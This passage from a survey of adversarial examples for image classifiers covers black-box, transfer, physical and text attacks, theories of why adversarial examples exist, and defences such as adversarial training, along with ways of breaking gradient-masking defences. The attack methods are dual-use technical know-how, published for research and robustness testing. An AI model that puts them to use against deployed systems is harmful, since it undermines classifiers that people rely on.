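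The result is a distance for each image, which shows how easy that image is to attack compared with others, whereas PGD shows only whether an attack succeeds at one budget. The true minimum distance may be smaller. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes a later attack that searches for this minimum by treating the boundary between two classes as locally flat and moving towards it. Each restart begins at a random point half as far from the original image as the closest adversarial example found so far.

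A universal perturbation is a single δ that works on many images. The attacker maximises the average loss over a collection of images, using the same change for all of them:

maximise (1/N) · [L(f(x₁ + δ; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(x_N + δ; θ), y_N)], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker can compute one change for a whole collection of images in advance, then add it to images outside that collection. This attack is weaker, since one shared change can never raise the average loss more than the best separate change for each image. Chen and Liu note that the same idea extends to a change that has to work on several networks at once.

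### Attacks without the gradient

An attacker without the parameters cannot backpropagate, but can estimate the gradient from the network's outputs. If the system returns probabilities, the attacker can raise one colour value slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the two losses. Estimating a full gradient this way takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, so 20 steps of PGD would take about 123,000. Practical attacks use rougher estimates that need fewer queries, for example by changing many values at once in random directions. If the system returns only the winning label, small changes to the image usually leave that label the same. According to Chen and Liu, attackers then use extra queries to explore the loss around an image and estimate the gradient from the results.

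The other approach, transfer, is to make adversarial examples on a substitute network and use them against the target, which takes few queries or none. Szegedy and colleagues found that networks with different designs, or trained on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. Biggio and colleagues had a similar result with PDF files. Attacks made using a substitute trained on only 100 files, labelled by the target detector, worked almost as well as attacks made with full knowledge of the target.

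Transfer depends heavily on the substitute and on the attack. Seven steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 50.0% when the attacker used the network's own gradient. Accuracy was 64.2% on examples made with a separately trained copy that had the same defence, and 86.0% on examples made with a copy trained only on ordinary images, which was little worse than with no attack. An attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss reduced accuracy to 46.8% with direct access but only to 78.7% by transfer. Examples fitted very closely to one network may therefore work less well on another.

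### Printed objects

So far the attacker has been able to set each colour value exactly, but this is impossible if the network receives its images from a camera, because printing, lighting and the angle of the photograph all change the values. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped the pictures automatically. They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly after this process. Many of the images still caused errors, although the attack had not been adapted for use with a camera.

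*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, but printing destroyed the effect of ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations. The attack worked when it computed its loss from the network's predictions on the printed and photographed image, and in many cases accuracy fell to zero. The two experiments used different phones, and the 2024 paper identifies the printer as the main obstacle, so whether an unadapted attack works may depend a good deal on the equipment.

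A more general remedy is to include the expected distortions in the problem. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) does this with a method called expectation over transformation:

maximise the average of L(f(T(x + δ); θ), y) over random transformations T

Each T might rotate the image or change its size or lighting. The attacker draws several transformations at every step and averages their gradients, so that δ does not depend on one exact view. The method also works for three-dimensional objects.

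The budget often changes as well. Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition using printed eyeglass frames worn by the attacker. The attack could change the colours of the frames by any amount but could not change anything else. The frames are visible, so the attack relies on people finding them unremarkable rather than failing to notice them.

### Text and other discrete inputs

A colour value can rise by 0.03, but a word cannot. A language network first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. However, a small step in that direction nearly always ends at a point that belongs to no word. Biggio and colleagues proposed a way round this for discrete inputs in general, which is to consider only valid changes and choose the one that best matches the direction of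 the gradient. For text, the attacker can estimate the effect of replacing word a with word b as

(embedding of b − embedding of a) · gradient

and then run the network on the best candidates. The check is necessary because a change of word is a large step, for which the linear approximation may be poor.

Researchers have also not agreed on what the budget should measure for text, as they have for images with limits such as ε = 8/255. For spam, Biggio and colleagues suggest limiting the number of words that the attacker may change, so that the message keeps its meaning. But deleting the single word "not" from "this is not safe" reverses its meaning, and a message can keep its meaning even when every word is changed, so no simple count of changes shows whether the meaning has been preserved.

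### Where the search fails

In Biggio and colleagues' first experiments, neural networks seemed much harder to evade than linear detectors. The network's score was almost flat around most malicious files, so the search stopped after a few steps. The network's final output g lay between 0 and 1, and its gradient contained the factor g(1 − g), which is about 0.001 when g is 0.999. Many of the attacks succeeded when they added a term that drew the search towards known legitimate files, which showed that the first search had missed adversarial examples that existed.

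In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training, and the other two were trained to resist budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. With an attack budget of 0.1, the ordinary network usually failed at the first step. The average loss of the other two levelled off at similar values, 0.39 and 0.44, before the attack ended.

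Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because the two resistant networks had similar curves but very different robust accuracies, 8% and 68%. But those accuracies are for a budget of 0.2. The curves are for a budget of 0.1, where the networks scored 73% and 75%, so their similarity is unsurprising. The results on gradient direction are better evidence, and they show that a smooth path for the attack is not a sign of a weak network. At the first step, successive gradients were closely aligned in one network (an average cosine similarity of 0.76) and hardly aligned in the other (0.20), yet the two were about equally robust at a budget of 0.1.

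A more basic problem is that the loss PGD maximises is not quite what the attacker wants. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while an error requires some other class to have a higher one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, show this with two altered versions of the same image:

| | Probability of the correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Loss | Result |
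|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 30.3% | 20.2% | 1.196 | Still correct |
| Second version | 34.7% | 57.5% | 1.057 | Wrong |

PGD would select the first version because its loss is higher, although only the second is an adversarial example. With ten classes, the network must be right if it assigns the correct class a probability above 50%, and wrong if it assigns it less than 10%. Between those probabilities, which correspond to losses of 0.69 and 2.30, the loss alone does not determine whether the network is right.

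Liu and colleagues found that one attack succeeded where another failed on about 1.5% to 3% of images in their tests on CIFAR-10. In one comparison, with 500 steps for each attack, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack both succeeded on 54.7% of the images. PGD alone succeeded on another 1.8%, and Carlini and Wagner's attack alone on another 1.6%, so neither could replace the other.

The SDM attack first lowers the probability of the correct class and then, in later stages, concentrates the remaining probability on one wrong class. Its gain over PGD depended on the defence. For one network with a budget of 8/255, SDM raised the share of misclassified images from 56.6% to 58.8%. For another with the same design but a different defence, it raised the share from 48.5% to 54.4%, so PGD alone would have overstated that network's robust accuracy by about six points. Testing only with PGD could therefore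 also distort comparisons between defences.

SDM does not always find the most errors, though Liu and colleagues say it did at every budget they tried. In their own CIFAR-10 results, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size found slightly more errors at L-infinity budgets of 16/255 and above (for example, 98.3% against 97.9% at 20/255). On one large ImageNet network, AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, also found slightly more errors than SDM (70.5% against 70.3%), but it took 112 hours of computing, compared with about 3 for SDM.

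## Why adversarial examples exist

A network that classifies 95% of new photographs correctly will still misclassify slightly altered versions of nearly all of them. The gradient methods find these altered versions but do not show why they exist, and researchers have not agreed on an explanation. The three best-known explanations are the near-linearity of networks, the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, and patterns in the data that predict the class but are easy to alter. A fourth, from 2026, concerns how much of image space a network confidently assigns to each class.

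### Networks that are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes to the input add up in deep networks much as they do in a linear classifier, because designers choose nearly linear components, such as ReLU, to make training easier. By contrast, earlier researchers had speculated that deep networks were too irregular, with errors scattered through image space in tiny pockets.

Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence against the view that errors lie in pockets. When they moved a handwritten digit further and further along the gradient-sign direction, they found long, unbroken stretches of wrong predictions. If the errors lay in pockets, a slightly longer step would miss them. There would also be little reason to expect two networks to make the same mistake. But when the researchers gave adversarial examples made for a deep network to a much simpler classifier with linear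 scores, the two predicted the same wrong digit in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong.

A radial basis function (RBF) network is far less linear, since it is confident only near points it has learned. Its prediction matched the deep network's wrong answer only 54.3% of the time. It still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. However, Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper models of this kind well. Every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error on its training data.

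Linearity is only part of the explanation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that some adversarial examples lie where the network is far from linear, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. PGD's advantage over a single-step attack also shows that curvature matters. The linear account explains why one easily computed step does so much damage to an undefended network, but not why training produces weights that such a step can exploit.

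### Rare errors in many dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether a small error rate alone might be enough to cause adversarial examples. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD still found errors, even when restricted to the sphere, where the correct answer could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

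This happens because almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. The best way to keep errors far from everything else is to gather them in a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap that holds just 1% of the surface reaches nearly down to the equator, where most of the other points are. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

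Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions gives 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21. The bound applies to any classifier, and three networks of very different designs came close to it.

On the spheres, the only way to make a network much more robust is to reduce its ordinary errors, but Gilmer and colleagues found that this is not true for handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3, so the geometry of the digits allows much more robustness than the network had. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, has also raised robust accuracy without reducing ordinary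 errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

In another experiment on the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues started with a simpler network whose parameters classified every point correctly, then trained it in the ordinary way. The average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps PGD could find adversarial examples. Ordinary training can therefore create adversarial examples in a network that had none.

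### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues propose that many adversarial examples exploit something the network was right to learn. They define a feature as any number f(x) that one can compute from an image. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst allowed change:

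average of the smallest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is fragile, or "non-robust" in their terms. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are fragile.

The most accurate classifier may even rely most on fragile features. Suppose an input has two independent coordinates. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.0004. If both are normally distributed, the most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 250. The second coordinate predicts the class very reliably because its averages lie five standard deviations from zero, but a change of 0.2 reverses the class it indicates.

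To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. For each training image they picked a class t and used PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network predict t.
3. They labelled the altered image t, so a picture that people see as a frog might now have the label "horse".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
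5. They tested the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The new network scored 63.3% when the experimenters had picked t at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so all frogs were labelled "horse", for example. A network that learned from the visible animals would call real frogs horses and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps to classify ordinary photographs.

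This would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features. In a comparison of five network designs, the original network's adversarial examples transferred most often to the designs that learned most from the relabelled images.

Researchers who had doubted the result ended up replicating it, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduced it again on CIFAR-10. Researchers disagree about what it means. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features in the perturbations could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random version. This objection is weaker for the version with fixed wrong labels, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly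 Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it also worked on the normal test set. Wallace therefore regards the relabelling experiment as one case of a more general effect, learning from a model's errors.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs adversarial examples that reflect flaws in one classifier and no property of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and note that these examples do not transfer to other networks and cannot teach a new network to classify. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that networks with random parameters also have adversarial examples. Such networks have learned no features, so fragile features cannot be the only cause.

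Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove fragile features from the data. For each training image, they built a new one that produced nearly the same values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these filtered images gave 21.9% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0% for ordinary training on the originals and 70.9% for adversarial training. The benefit shrinks at larger budgets. In the 2026 replication, at 8/255 in L-infinity, the adversarially trained network scored 61.6% and the one trained on filtered images scored 2.0%.

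### The images a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider all possible images and ask which of them a network confidently calls a cat. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. For a class c, it contains every image x with

p(c | x) > 0.9

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to c. The set includes many photographs of cats, along with anything else that the network accepts as one.

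Nobody can list such a set, so Salvatore and colleagues sample it. Each sample starts as random noise, with every colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent then raises the logarithm of p(c | x), clipping the colour values to the permitted range, until the probability passes 0.9. Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown that a single gradient step from random noise made a CIFAR-10 network assign a chosen class in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten classes.

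The dimension of a set is roughly the number of independent directions in which its members vary. The main measure that Salvatore and colleagues use is the participation ratio. It depends on the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is only 1.4, because one direction accounts for most of the variance. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more similar as the dimension rises. This measure requires exponentially more samples in higher dimensions, so it gives only a lower bound for networks.

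For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The neighbour measure was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similarly high values, which were no lower for real descriptions than for a string of random letters.

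Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" between the network's classes and human ones, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They propose that it gives rise to adversarial examples. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so any photograph of a frog is close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

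They work out the link between dimension and distance for a toy case, in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional image space. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. With D = 3,072, it is 509 for d = 20 and 2 for d = 3,060. The second term covers the ellipsoid's own directions, for images that lie beyond its edge. With the radii that Salvatore and colleagues chose, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the most that a budget of 8/255 allows. The toy model therefore supports the trend without predicting how far an attacker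 has to move an image.

### A correlation and a proposed cause

Salvatore and colleagues then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. In networks with higher robust accuracy, the sets had lower dimension and lay farther from both random images and real photographs. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had participation ratios of about 250, roughly 25 times the value for photographs, and most of the samples looked like noise. A few of the lowest-dimensional sets did yield recognisable animals. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, these were the sets for deer, dog and horse, with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

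These findings show a correlation across networks that other researchers had trained, and only the toy model causally links dimension to distance. Adversarial training might lower the dimension as a side effect of making networks robust in some other way. The threshold of 0.9 may also make robust networks' sets look smaller, because it is much stricter for them. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability even to test images they classify correctly, while standard ones often give 95% or more.

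By the same formula, a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the standard network's value. That network's samples have evidently moved very little from their starting points. This fits the claim that the set passes close to everything, but it also means that, with this sampling method, dimension and distance partly measure the same thing.

In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) found the opposite relationship for a different kind of robustness. They took random flat slices through image space and looked for the lowest-dimensional slice that still contained an image with a class probability of 50%. The fewer dimensions the slice needed, the higher the dimension of the set of such images. They too found dimensions above 3,000 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, but among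 the networks they compared, those with higher dimensions resisted random noise and image corruption better. The two results may be compatible, because the studies used different measures and only the later one tested attacks, but lower dimension does not always go with greater robustness.

Salvatore and colleagues also compare adversarial examples to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values and intentions. They call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment, and suggest that getting systems to behave well across an exponentially large range of images and text may be harder still. Their experiments cover only image classification.

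### Robust networks and human categories

If robustness and agreement with human perception rise together, robust networks should sort images much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* by taking four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and searching for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. For example, one might predict "lion" and the other "race car". An image generator produced the candidates, so they contained object-like forms instead of noise. Sixty participants chose between the two disputed classes for 1,008 such images, with ten people judging each image.

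On images designed to make two networks disagree, each network matched a participant's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four networks had to average about 50%, because each human answer agreed with exactly one of the two networks being compared. The design still allowed one network to score far above the others, but none did. Even on images that all ten people classified the same way, no network did clearly better than chance.

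Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the images, so the way the images were made did not predetermine these networks' scores. Their responses matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people's responses significantly more often.

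The study included no ordinary networks, so it does not rule out an improvement from adversarial training. In 2020, Golan and colleagues had compared robust networks with ordinary ones in the same way, and people tended to agree with the robust network. Reznik and colleagues also tested only networks trained on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. This kind of adversarial training constrains a network only very close to its training images and does not determine where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" should run elsewhere.

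These results are consistent with the central claim of Salvatore and colleagues, who hold that full robustness requires sets of images with human-like dimension and find that no current network has them. But the results count against using robust accuracy to measure progress towards human categories. Dimension is also too coarse to measure that progress, since two sets can have the same dimension and contain entirely different images.

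### Which explanations fit together

The linearity and fragile-feature explanations are compatible, because the first describes how small changes add up and the second describes what those changes affect. Research on how networks store features may add a third part to the explanation. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. A change aimed at one concept then disturbs others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that this overlap was enough to make networks vulnerable in synthetic tests. They offer it as a complement to the other explanations.

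Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed superposition. In a full-sized image network, they showed only that changing robustness changed superposition, so the direction of cause is less clear. Giving a network more room for its features while keeping the data the same could test their view. If superposition is the main cause, robustness should rise even though the network could still learn fragile features from the data.

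Fragile features and high-dimensional sets are harder to separate as explanations. Salvatore and colleagues argue that fragile features cannot explain why robust networks have smaller sets overall. But a network that ignored thousands of fragile patterns would need larger changes before it became confident, which could shrink its sets. Measuring the sets of a network trained on the filtered images of Ilyas and colleagues would show whether removing fragile features is enough to lower the dimension. The reverse experiment would be to train a network directly for low-dimensional sets, without adversarial examples, and then attack it. If its robust accuracy did not improve, low dimension would look like a by-product of robustness rather than its cause.

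## Defences against adversarial examples and how they are tested

Adversarial training has held up better than any other defence. The developer attacks a network while it is learning and teaches it the right answers to the altered inputs. Many other defences looked stronger at first, usually because their inventors had tested them with weak attacks, but later failed. Proofs of robustness can replace tests, but so far they cover only small changes to the input or networks that are much less accurate.

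### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues gave the method its general form by putting the attacker's problem inside the developer's:

minimise over θ: the mean over images of [ the largest L(f(x + δ; θ), y) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

This is a min-max problem. The attacker picks the δ that maximises the loss for the current parameters, and the developer picks the parameters that minimise this maximum loss. If training brought it close to zero, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on the training images. But nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network, so training uses PGD to approximate it, and the trained network is not guaranteed to be robust.

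For their CIFAR-10 network, one training step went like this:

1. The computer draws a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. It moves every colour value by a random amount of up to 8/255, then runs seven steps of PGD of size 2/255, leaving θ alone.
3. It computes ∇θ L on the altered images, still with the correct labels.
4. It updates θ in the usual way.

If the attack has made the network classify a picture of a frog as a cat, for example, the update makes the network more likely to classify that altered picture as a frog. Each update also changes the network slightly, so the attack has to be run afresh for the next batch.

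Step 3 treats δ as fixed, although the best δ depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because it shows that the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss with δ fixed at the maximum. Its conditions don't quite hold here, because ReLU has a kink at zero and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

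The attack used in training has to be strong enough. With large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to recognise the narrow set of images that FGSM produces, and PGD still defeated them. The network also has to be large enough. Some small networks that could learn to classify digits in ordinary training learned nothing useful when trained against PGD and gave the same answer for every image. A larger network is needed because the boundary between classes has to avoid a whole box of altered versions around each image, which makes it more complicated than a boundary that only separates the images themselves.

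### What adversarial training costs

Each step of a PGD attack needs its own run of backpropagation, so using the attack in training adds a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust networks also benefit from far more data. The best network in that study was trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

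Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduced the computation needed for each image. They did most of the training on shrunken images with attacks of only one or two steps, then finished with a short period of training on full-sized images with three-step attacks. This let them train a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images. They estimate that using full-sized images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

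Adversarial training also makes networks worse at classifying unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% on these images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Papers on new defences seldom report the accuracy after ordinary training, so Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, looked it up for nearly all of 186 robust networks. The robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because no figure had been published for the same one. With exact matches only, the average loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

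Fragile features are one explanation for this trade-off. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the most accurate classifier relies mainly on the second coordinate, which is fragile, and makes about two errors in ten million. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.2 makes it wrong almost every time. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 84% of the time without an attack and 79% of the time under the same attack. The developer has to choose between accuracy and robustness because the attacker can reverse the feature that makes the most accurate classifier so accurate.

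Developers can also adjust the balance between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with a loss called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the unaltered and altered images. The penalty is multiplied by a constant β, and a larger β makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

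More data and larger networks seem to reduce the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images. The best robust CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, only about one point below the ordinary network that the field uses as a standard reference, although the reference network is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%, so the robust network makes over twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered images as they do.

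### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.3, its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker's budget passed 0.3.

A network trained against attacks under one measure of distance can be vulnerable under another, even when the total change is modest. Wang and colleagues tested ImageNet networks trained only against L-infinity attacks. Their tests included L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes and so allow large changes to a few values. One of the strongest earlier networks scored 56.2% against L-infinity attacks, 47.9% against L2 attacks and 23.9% against L1 attacks. Their own largest network scored 71.0%, 70.4% and 46.7%. Scale therefore nearly closed the gap for L2 at these budgets but left a gap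 of 24 points for L1. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness testing, reports a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where the usual score and the worst score over several norms differed by an average of 23.5 points across ten networks.

A developer can train against several kinds of attack at once, but has to think of them first.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Most other defences made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them. Researchers call this gradient masking, in which the defended network has no useful gradient for an attack to follow.

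A defence might round each colour value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before passing the image to an ordinary network. A tiny change to a value of 0.24 leaves the rounded value at 0.2, so the derivative of the rounding step is zero. Backpropagation multiplies by that zero, so PGD gets a zero gradient and does not move from its starting point. But the network behind the rounding step is as fragile as before, and a change of 8/255 is enough to raise 0.24 to a value that rounds to 0.3. An attacker who knows which values to change can still fool the network.

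Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three ways in which defences did this, and a way round each:

- **Shattered gradients** come from steps such as rounding, whose derivatives are zero, missing or wrong. The attacker runs the defence normally in the forward direction. In the backward direction, the attacker replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation, often one that simply passes the gradient through unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
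- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network at each use, so that a single gradient is a poor guide. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as in the attacks on printed objects.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that clean up the image in a long loop of repeated computations. The attacker searches instead among images that the loop would leave unchanged, and so never has to compute a gradient through it.

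They then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as resistant to white-box attackers, and seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially, within the budgets set in the defences' own papers. Used alone, the six kept accuracy of 9% or less under attack. The seventh, which its inventors had tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and one of them, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47%.

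The inventors had tested all nine against attacks. But a failed attack may mean either that no adversarial example exists or that the search was poor, and in seven cases it was the search. Athalye and colleagues list signs that can help to tell these apart:

- A single-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
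- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images.

The last sign proves that the evaluation contains an error. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell what it showed. They had seen a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

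### Attacks built for one defence

The attacks in that study were adaptive, meaning that Athalye and colleagues designed them with knowledge of how each defence worked. After 2018, more inventors of defences tried adaptive attacks on their own work. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry examined thirteen defences from the main machine learning conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and broke them all. Most of these defences had come with some kind of adaptive test. No single attack worked on all of them. Tramèr and colleagues identified which part of each defence stopped ordinary attacks and then removed that obstacle, often with a simpler attack than the inventors had used.

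One of the thirteen defences changed the network's nonlinear function so that each layer kept only its few largest values and set the rest to zero. A small change to the input can alter which values are kept, so the output jumps and its gradient at any one point is of little use to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by estimating the gradient from many nearby points, and their attack reduced the accuracy of one such network to 0.16%.

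The inventor of a defence has an incentive to stop attacking it too early, because good adaptive attacks take a lot of time and each one that succeeds weakens the paper. An outsider has the opposite incentive, and needs only one working attack to refute the inventor's argument that none exists.

### AutoAttack and the public leaderboard

A standard test that needs no tuning can at least catch the commonest mistakes. AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image, and the image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail:

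- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a different loss, aimed at particular wrong classes;
- the boundary attack that searches for the smallest change;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches of the image and uses no gradient at all.

The second loss guards against accidental gradient masking. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 leaves its predictions unchanged but moves the highest probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy almost vanishes. The second loss divides one difference between logits by another, so the factor of 100 cancels. Square Attack covers cases where the gradient is misleading for other reasons.

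AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, finds noticeably more errors than PGD alone. In a study by Reznik and colleagues, four ImageNet networks had robust accuracies between 46.5% and 63.9% against PGD with 100 steps, and between 42.2% and 62.3% against AutoAttack. The weakest network lost the most, 4.3 points. Croce and colleagues note that AutoAttack lowered almost all of the robust accuracies that defence papers had originally reported.

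The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack to rank networks. It excludes defences that have zero gradients, randomness, or an optimisation loop. These three features correspond closely to the three kinds of gradient masking. According to RobustBench, such defences often only make gradient attacks harder, unless they come with a proof of robustness. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks run by others and lists the lowest known score for each network.

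The network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first in RobustBench's 2026 list for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The network by Mądry and colleagues, tested in the same way, has 44.04%. Two defences published at leading conferences have only 0.28% (ICCV 2019) and 0.26% (ICLR 2020).

On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, half as large. Wang and colleagues reached 71.0%, which appears to be the best result so far, up from the previous record of 59.6%. Scores from different datasets should not be compared, because both the budgets and the number of classes differ. Small differences within one dataset can also mislead. One ImageNet network scored 62.3% on 1,000 images in the study by Reznik and colleagues, and what seems to be the same network scored 59.6% on 5,000 images in that of Wang and colleagues. A score measured on 1,000 images has a standard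 error of about 1.5 points from sampling alone.

### Why the scores can only fall

Salvatore and colleagues note that an AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy. RobustBench records several cases in which a stronger attack lowered the score. In the three cases below, researchers added a new component to an already robust network.

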